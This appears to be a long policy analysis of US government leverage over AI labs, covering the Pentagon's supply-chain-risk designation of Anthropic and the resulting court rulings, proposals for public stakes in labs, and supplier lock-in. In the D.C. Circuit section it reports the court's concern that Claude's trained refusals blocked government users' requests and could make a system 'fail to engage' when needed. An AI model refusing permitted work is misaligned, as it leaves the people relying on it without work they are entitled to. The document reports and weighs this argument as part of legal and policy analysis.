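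Smaller companies may lose most if the White House's AI testing framework stays secret. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned Trump that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could entrench them and lead to regulatory capture. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Public Citizen to the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, which both advocate free markets. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some security details but asked it to publish the standards and procedures.

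The framework favours developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, over the biggest labs in one respect. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that they would not test these models for now, 高 reported. Their developers therefore avoid a review that OpenAI and Anthropic have to plan for. However, they have no official test results to show cautious customers, and no published rule sets out when the exemption might end. It may not last, because officials cannot recall an open-weight model as they recalled Fable 5. Once people have downloaded copies, it is too late for an effective restriction, which has to be imposed before release.

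## What the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows about bargaining power

Months before officials restricted Fable 5, the government was in a dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces may use Claude. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses, while the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted no limits beyond the law. Because Anthropic sued, much of the negotiation is on the public record, including what each side stood to lose.

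### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that Anthropic had first agreed these limits with the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025. The July agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years.

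That autumn the Pentagon planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon then asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons unaided, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide policy.

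The mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Officials took the question as a warning that the company might object in the middle of a mission. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the court record contains no sign that anyone at the company tried to stop it.

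Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that it was too important to do without. They were still effective pressure because Anthropic had reason to fear both.

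Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade the military's contractors and suppliers to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

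The formal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic a "hostile" party. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close". The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

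### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Both require officials to find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Their definitions of the danger differ by a few words, which largely explains why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
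|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passed in 2010 for the Pentagon | Part of a 2018 law for federal agencies generally |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
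| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled them unlawful in August. She read Section 3252 as covering hidden attacks by enemies, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty.

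The government's evidence weakened as the case went on. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation, but he dropped the claim a week later. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that, once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access it, change how it behaves or see what users type. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but it conceded that this is true of any AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was a lack of trust, which the memorandum blamed partly on the company's statements to the press.

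The procedure was faulty too. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, the government's negotiator, wrote it instead. The record contains no discussion of what milder steps officials had considered. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. She rejected only the penalties that went further, and she turned down a separate claim that Trump's order had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

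### The ruling in Washington

The case under the 2018 law depended on the meaning of the verb "manipulate". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for.

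The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, without implying a bad motive, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade body that supported Anthropic in court. On those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse a task is manipulating its design to deny a function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. He also worried that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when soldiers needed it, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

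Some of the refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic helped it fix the problem. Lin also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits in the Pentagon's case.

Katsas could answer that Anthropic might build those limits into the next version. The Pentagon tests each version before deciding whether to install it. This is a real safeguard, but a test might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare battlefield conditions. That is the best argument for the majority's view of the facts, though the government offered no evidence in Lin's court that its testing was inadequate.

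Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). She argued that Congress meant the law to address deceptive acts by hostile parties, such as sabotage by a foreign power, and that it does not cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor who rejects the secretary's terms risks being officially labelled a threat to national security. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines.

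The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) tests the majority's reading with the examples of a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection and a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The logistics company is a weak example because the 2018 law covers information technology. The cloud provider fits much better because it controls whether the product works, and its reasonable motive would not matter under the majority's reading.

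### Whether the rulings conflict

The two decisions are compatible in how they read the statutes. Only the statute in the California case requires an "adversary", and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term. The refusal and the public statements came within days of each other and made the same points, so the sequence of events fits both accounts. Michael's friendly email of 4 March supports Lin's finding, because it suggests that he still considered Anthropic an acceptable supplier. Hegseth's January order supports the D.C. Circuit's,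 because it shows that the Pentagon wanted the term from every AI company, whatever the company said in public.

Anthropic's loss in Washington matters more to contractors than its win in California. Companies working for the Pentagon may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in that work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. They can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it. Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation remains in place, according to the National Law Review.

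On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026) makes a related argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own records point to a narrower purpose. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Full courts rarely grant such requests, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. If the court refuses, the company can ask the Supreme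 Court to hear the case.

### What each side stood to lose

In February the Pentagon needed Anthropic more than Hegseth's language suggested. According to Ball, Claude had until very recently been the only language model available for classified work, which includes intelligence and combat operations. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. Yet he gave the department six months to switch, and Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it failed to help in the meantime. Neither step would have been necessary if the department could have replaced Claude immediately.

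Anthropic could have used those months as leverage by threatening to withdraw early. Instead, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. These offers supported the company's claim that it was not a saboteur, but gave up most of the bargaining power it had from being hard to replace.

The government's leverage came mostly from the threat to Anthropic's business beyond its own contract. The July agreement brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year. The company told the California court that losing its business with federal agencies and defence contractors could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum yearly value. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

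These are Anthropic's figures, and it had reason to stress the damage. Lin's injunction of 26 March also stopped most of the measures before anyone could see their full effect. But the figures show why Hegseth's order to contractors mattered so much. It used the Pentagon's power over thousands of companies to punish Anthropic, and it was the part of the campaign with no legal basis. Without it, the designation reaches only the work contractors do for the Pentagon. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers even told Lin at a preliminary stage that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write military software.

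The D.C. Circuit gave less weight to Anthropic's losses. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran had begun within days of the February deadline.

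### Eight other suppliers

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The agreements removed much of Anthropic's remaining bargaining power with the department. In February, losing Claude would have left classified users without a language model, but with other models available, it would mean extra work and perhaps a worse product.

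Even with the agreements, the department could not replace Claude until it had installed and tested the new models and rebuilt the software that depended on it. But it has to do most of that work only once, and after that it can credibly threaten to drop any single supplier.

The agreements also affect the eight companies' bargaining position. Hegseth's January order applied to all new AI contracts, so the companies presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. A lab that later wanted to forbid some military use would know that rivals had already agreed to allow it, and that the Pentagon had tried to ruin the last company that refused. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon may care more that other companies accepted the terms it wanted.

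### Why officials still wanted Mythos

Having many suppliers helps the government less when one of them has something the others lack, as Anthropic did with Mythos. On 17 April, ten days after the company announced the model, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model, and the White House's budget office started drafting procedures so that other agencies could use it.

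Seven weeks earlier Trump had written of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", but the White House was now looking for a way round its own ban. For civilian agencies the obstacle was mainly political, since Lin had suspended Trump's order. The National Security Agency faced a legal obstacle, because it belongs to the Defense Department and the D.C. Circuit had just left the department's other designation in force. The agency was nonetheless adopting a new Anthropic model, while the rest of the department had orders to remove the old ones.

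Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software, and she is persuasive on that point. Her argument is weaker against the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, which concerned refusals. If a model declines a request, an agency looking for flaws in computer networks can try again or use another tool, but a soldier under fire may not be able to. The majority also described the government's continued work with Anthropic as limited, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer disputes.

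A lab with a uniquely powerful model can expect officials to both court and restrict it. Mythos brought Anthropic access to officials, but it didn't win back the Pentagon's business or persuade the department to accept the two limits. Its abilities also gave the government a new reason to intervene, which it did in June with export controls. Anthropic's advantage was also brief. By late June officials were worried enough about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to ask for a limited release, which suggests a rival had come close within three months.

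### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The Pentagon's supporters see the dispute as a question of democracy. Voters choose the president, and Congress can question the defence secretary, but nobody elected Anthropic's management. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter vital technology is dangerous even if it intends no harm. The institute, a think tank close to the administration, submitted the only outside brief supporting the government. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* raises a similar worry with a different argument, calling the company's terms "reverse regulation", in which private firms tell public institutions how they may use a critical technology.

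The most troubling example came from Michael, who told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Few people would want a commander to wait for a chief executive's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions, and Amodei has said publicly that those decisions belong to the Pentagon.

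But suppliers routinely set conditions, and the government had accepted Anthropic's for about two years while giving the company a top-secret clearance and praising its work. A company's refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer cannot get the product elsewhere, so the democratic argument was most convincing in February, when no other language model was in regular classified use. It was much weaker after the eight new agreements in May. If the Pentagon's main concern was depending on one company's conscience, those agreements addressed it more directly than the designation did.

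People who defend Anthropic's limits reply that elected governments also need checks, and that "lawful" is a loose standard when the executive interprets the law, often in secret. American agencies can already buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Sorting through those records once took so many analysts that agencies could not track everyone, but a capable model might let a few analysts do it. Congress did not consider that possibility when it wrote the surveillance laws. A developer also knows better than its customers where a model is unreliable, which matters if the model controls weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, although their companies compete with it.

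Relying on companies for this is risky because they choose their own limits and can change them. Anthropic's two limits happen to match widely shared fears about surveillance and robotic weapons, but another owner might refuse to help defend a particular ally, or relax a limit in return for a contract. Private promises also tend to weaken under commercial pressure. According to Tech Policy Press, most of seven companies had quietly retreated from earlier commitments by 2025. And one lab's refusal does not stop the government if another lab will supply the model.

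Congress could write the two limits into law. They would then bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and no supplier would need to enforce them. But the president, who has already rejected the same limits in a contract, would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto.

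## What government shareholding would change

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to gain control as a customer. The Trump administration has also been making the government a part-owner of American companies, and both Trump and OpenAI have raised the idea of doing the same with AI labs. How much control this would bring depends on the rights that come with the shares.

### What a share can carry

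An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits, through dividends or a rise in the share's price, and usually a vote. Shareholders elect the directors and approve large steps such as a merger, but they do not vote on when to release a model or which customers to serve. A government with 5 per cent of the votes could influence those decisions only by winning over other shareholders, while one with a majority could normally choose the whole board.

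A government that can appoint a director gains influence sooner, because directors see internal plans and can question managers before they act. But company law generally requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders, so a government-appointed director could not openly put national policy first.

A golden share lets its holder veto certain company decisions, even if the holder owns little of the company. The U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. It reportedly gives officials a say over moving the company abroad, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. A golden share in an AI lab could let officials block a model's release while other shareholders kept all the profit.

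### The Intel stake and the wider portfolio

By late October 2026 the second Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). The deals totalled around $30 billion, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures reported by Mint. Fourteen were in semiconductors and at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources. Earlier administrations also took stakes in companies, but since the 1950s mostly in temporary rescues, such as those Congress authorised in the 2008 financial crisis.

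The largest holding is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion (about $20.50 a share). The government had already awarded Intel all of this money but had not yet paid it. About $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States, and $3.2 billion from other awards, according to Particle.news' *Trump Says He Should Have Sought a Bigger U.S. Stake in Intel*.

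The US government's stake in Intel is passive. It comes with no board seat and no special rights to information, according to Intel's filing as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It received a five-year warrant to buy roughly 5 per cent more of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories.

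The stake has been a very good investment so far. It was worth $36 billion in April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, and later reached $61 billion, but by late October it had fallen to roughly $41 billion. That $20 billion drop took only weeks and was more than twice what the government had paid for the whole stake. The gains are all unrealised, and selling so many shares at once would probably lower the price.

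Becoming a shareholder can leave a government with less say over a company than it had as a funder. Intel's grants had come with commitments to build factories, and officials could demand the money back if the company failed to meet them. In exchange for a passive share in Intel's profits, the Commerce Department paid out the money sooner and released the company from most of those commitments as far as the law allowed.

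The public also has few ways to track these investments. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reported that federal budget rules count share purchases as spending but barely recognise the returns. Unlisted companies have no stock-market filings for the public to check, and OpenAI was still unlisted when it discussed giving the government shares.

### Whether the deals are legal

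Few US statutes expressly allow the government to buy shares in a private company. The clearest example is the law that lets the Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, take minority stakes. For most other deals, officials have to argue that a broadly worded law allows the purchase because it does not forbid it.

The legal case for the government's stake in Intel is fairly strong. The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department give financial assistance on terms it considers appropriate, and does not prohibit taking shares in return. However, the Senate never adopted an amendment from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required the department to take equity or warrants. The Lawfare analysis, published soon after the deal, concluded that it probably complied with the letter of the law but not the spirit.

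The Pentagon's stakes appear to have a weaker legal basis. They include $1 billion in a missile business owned by the defence contractor L3Harris. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, considers them probably unlawful. The White House asked Congress for authority to make such investments in the 2026 defence bill, which suggests that its own lawyers had doubts, and Congress did not grant it. The Pentagon has cited the Defense Production Act, but the president must first certify a shortage and notify Congress, and Press found no sign that Trump had done so. It has also cited a fund for the defence industry, but in December 2025 Congress listed the ways officials may spend that fund, and buying shares is not among them.

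Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if Congress specifically authorises it. A small minority stake probably falls outside this rule. The major questions doctrine, which could limit the use of emergency powers against a lab, might also apply to a very large stake.

Courts have had little chance to settle these arguments, because a company that agrees to a deal rarely sues over it. The steel companies sued in 1952 because Truman had seized their mills without their consent, whereas Intel's board approved its deal.

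### How free Intel's consent was

Documents from a shareholder lawsuit show how much pressure a company can be under when it formally agrees to a government stake. Days before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign over past ties to China. According to board materials described in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The officer was also told that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should think about the benefits of a friend in the administration, including help with customers.

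This is Intel's account of what officials said, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain under seal at the company's request. But it fits the government's bargaining position at the time, since officials controlled billions of dollars that Intel needed. The board's consent disadvantaged Intel's other shareholders, whose combined stake shrank when the company issued new shares to the government.

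Officials have no comparable grants to withhold from the leading AI labs, but the labs do need other things from them, including contracts, prompt testing of new models and freedom from export controls. Lawfare predicts that someone would eventually sue if officials routinely demanded shares in return for permits. Press argues that competitors could bring challenges too. If the Pentagon owned part of OpenAI and chose it over Anthropic for a contract, Anthropic could challenge the award on the ground that the buyer had a financial interest in the winner. Courts have not yet ruled on such a claim.

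### Three plans for shares in AI labs

The proposals for AI companies are all meant to let the public benefit from the industry's growth, but they would give the government very different amounts of power.

| | OpenAI's reported offer | Senator Sanders's bill | President Trump's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 per cent, with other leading labs giving the same | 50 per cent of the largest AI companies | No figure |
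| How the government gets the shares | The companies give them | A one-time tax, paid in shares | By agreement with the companies |
| Votes | No terms reported | Full votes, used to block or promote decisions | Not specified |
| Use of the income | A public fund, perhaps paying dividends to citizens | Payments to citizens, health care, education and housing | "Pieces" for the American public |
| Status in early December 2026 | No agreement announced | Introduced in June, not passed | Still a possibility he mentions |

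Sam Altman first put the idea of a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The 5 per cent figure emerged in July, when the Financial Times reported early talks about a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan might need an act of Congress, according to Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). Trump ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that an executive order cannot create one.

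The Sanders bill would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly sales from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. Companies such as Google would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, so that the public received a share of only the AI business. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would manage the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by Congress. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, the commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals can conflict, and the summary does not rank them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need support from at least one other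 shareholder to pass one.

Trump's position has shifted only slightly. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that public stakes in AI companies could become almost "a partnership with the American public", according to a column by Mike Dolan for Reuters. He added that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics. In an interview published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the labs. When asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

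In late November, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*, the president told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most labs depend on. He had just helped Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regain his job after the board dismissed him. The government owned no Nvidia shares at the time, so a president evidently does not need a shareholding to influence who runs a company.

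Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted that the Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could still veto it if it passed.

### What citizens would receive

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year. That comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, if none of it goes to health care, education or housing.

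The same payout from OpenAI's offer would bring each American about $6 a year. This assumes a yearly dividend of 5 per cent on a 5 per cent stake, which was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Adding 5 per cent of Anthropic at its November offer price would raise the payment to around $14. Trump has said that such a plan would make the public "very rich", but that would require the companies to grow enormously or give up far more of their shares.

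Paying dividends from the fund would also weaken the control that Sanders wants. Young companies usually reinvest their cash, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments. If it received no dividends and sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares each year, a 50 per cent holding would fall to about 39 per cent after five years and 30 per cent after ten. After the first sale, the commission could block decisions only if other shareholders voted with it.

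### When the regulator owns shares

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, DeHaven compares a government that regulates companies it partly owns to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. Suppose officials consider delaying a new OpenAI model for safety reasons, and expect the delay to cut the company's $852 billion value by 10 per cent, or $85.2 billion. The government would lose $4.26 billion if it held 5 per cent of the shares, and $42.6 billion if it held 50 per cent.

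The 10 per cent figure is an illustration, and a short delay would probably do less harm. Anthropic still listed at about $1.1 trillion five months after officials forced its best public model offline for 18 days.

The loss on a small stake would hardly affect the federal budget. The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes profits at 21 per cent. If OpenAI became profitable and paid the full rate, a 5 per cent stake would raise the government's share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. A 50 per cent stake would raise it to about 60 cents. By this measure, the Sanders bill would create a serious conflict of interest, while OpenAI's offer would add little to the existing one.

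A small stake could still have a large political effect. Few people notice when a delayed model reduces future tax receipts, but anyone can look up the price of a listed share, and Trump often boasts about Intel's. In his October interview he said the stake had made the country about $60 billion, which was close to its peak value before subtracting the cost. Officials who want to report such gains have a reason to avoid announcing restrictions that would lower the share price. A fund that paid dividends would also give voters a reason to object to such restrictions.

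Owning part of only one lab would also give the government a financial reason to favour that lab over its rivals. If the government held 5 per cent of OpenAI and nothing else, a restriction on Anthropic that shifted $100 billion of value to OpenAI would earn the government $5 billion. With 5 per cent of both companies, its gain on one would cancel its loss on the other. OpenAI's suggestion that all the leading labs contribute would therefore remove the financial reason to favour one of them, but the government would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers and from free models that anyone can download.

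### Income without votes

Giving a government shares without votes could help keep politics out of a lab, but it would also remove an owner's usual way to deal with bad management. A shareholder with enough votes can replace directors who are taking reckless risks, while one without votes can sell or keep its shares and hope management improves. A government whose investment is in trouble can also give the company a contract, guarantee its loans, relax a rule or restrict a competitor. If it profits from the company but cannot direct it, it may use these powers to protect the company.

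If a government holds 5 per cent of a lab in non-voting shares and the lab has promised to buy more computing than it can afford, officials cannot make its managers cut back. They can give the lab a large contract, which supports the share price and lets the managers continue as before. The larger the holding, the more a collapse would embarrass the government, and the managers would know this when deciding how much risk to take.

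The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes such a stake as a route to becoming "too big to fail", like the banks that governments rescued in 2008. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, floated the idea of government rescue funds in late 2025 and quickly withdrew it, and Altman said that the government should not bail out AI companies. The company would receive no money for a gift of shares, so the gift would not itself be a bailout. The worry is that the government might later rescue a lab because it owned part of it, though it might also rescue a lab in which it owned nothing if the armed forces or enough businesses depended on it.

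Of the frontier labs, Anthropic is the one where shares would give a government the least control. Under its October filing for a stock market listing, the founders keep a majority of the votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors, so public shareholders have almost no say. If the ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9 per cent of the vote equally, a government with 5 per cent of them would have about 2.5 per cent of the vote. Half of them would be worth roughly $550 billion at the offer price but would carry only about 25 per cent of the vote, and the government would still lose any vote in which the founders opposed it.

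The Sanders bill seems to anticipate part of the problem, because it would require shares in exact proportion to existing ones. That works for a class with millions of shares, but a company cannot hand over half of a single share. Unless Congress rewrote the company's voting rules or created a golden share by law, the government would need the agreement of the founders and the trust, whose power it wanted to limit. Officials already had a more effective tool than shareholding in June, when they restricted Fable 5 without owning any of Anthropic.

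### Masnick's criticism and Kalash's safeguards

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) that talk of a public dividend disguises Trump's demand for a cut of the companies in return for not attacking them. The Intel documents, which came out later, make this easier to believe. OpenAI's offer fits less well, because Altman raised the idea more than a year before officials asked his company to limit GPT-5.6. He may have been seeking favour without being threatened. In Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby mentions goodwill and government contracts as possible motives. Rival labs would have reason to worry about either kind of bargain.

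Masnick also asks who would bear the loss if AI companies' values fell. Sanders's office answers that the companies would, since the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The government would not lose any money spent on shares, but citizens who relied on the dividend would still lose income, and a future government might spend public money to prop up the companies.

Kalash accepts small public stakes if strict rules separate them from the rest of government. A ring-fenced fund would hold the shares, rather than a ministry that buys or regulates AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial task. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in government purchasing and no automatic rescue.

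The Commerce Department arranged the Intel stake, issued the directive against Fable 5 and runs the centre that tests new models. If it held shares in labs under a similar arrangement, one department would invest in, test and restrict the same companies.

A separate fund would help most with routine decisions, because the officials who test a model would not be responsible for its maker's share price. It would do less to restrain a president who appoints both the regulators and the fund's managers, or who has his own money at stake. Fortune reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had raised the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust.

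Suspending the fund's votes would stop officials from using them to influence a model's output, but it would also create the problem of income without votes, which Kalash relies on the ban on rescues to limit. That ban would be hard to keep if a company's failure would shut down services that the government uses every day. The ban on favouritism in purchasing is easier to enforce because losing bidders have a reason to go to court.

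His less prominent proposals may be more useful here. He suggests that a lab receiving public support should have to keep critical government services running if it gets into difficulty, and to place safety documents or essential parts of its systems with a third party. Another supplier could then take over more easily, and officials could accept the company's failure. The government could write both requirements into its contracts without owning any shares.

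## How dependence on private suppliers gives firms power over the state

A government may be unable to run its offices without a company in which it owns no stake. This supplier lock-in usually develops as an agency buys a service, rebuilds its work around it, and loses the staff who could replace it. The agency then accepts terms it would once have refused.

### The one-dollar AI deals

US civilian agencies took the first step towards dependence on AI suppliers within months. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates federal purchases, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov, GSA's programme of bulk deals. These orders gave about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, though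 that figure includes people who rarely use them.

Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, warns that prices like these can lead to a long and costly dependence. He draws a comparison with the Department of Veterans Affairs, which in April 2025 signed a contract for Microsoft software worth $4.65 billion, or $930 million a year. He attributes the price to about 30 years of relying on one supplier. The department may be getting good value, so the price alone doesn't prove lock-in. A better test is how much the department would save by moving to a rival, after subtracting the cost of switching.

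ProPublica has published more direct evidence that free offers can work this way. It reported in 2024 that Microsoft gave federal agencies free upgrades to its security software in 2021, and that many began paying when the free period ended because replacing the software would have been costly. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent White House request to improve security.

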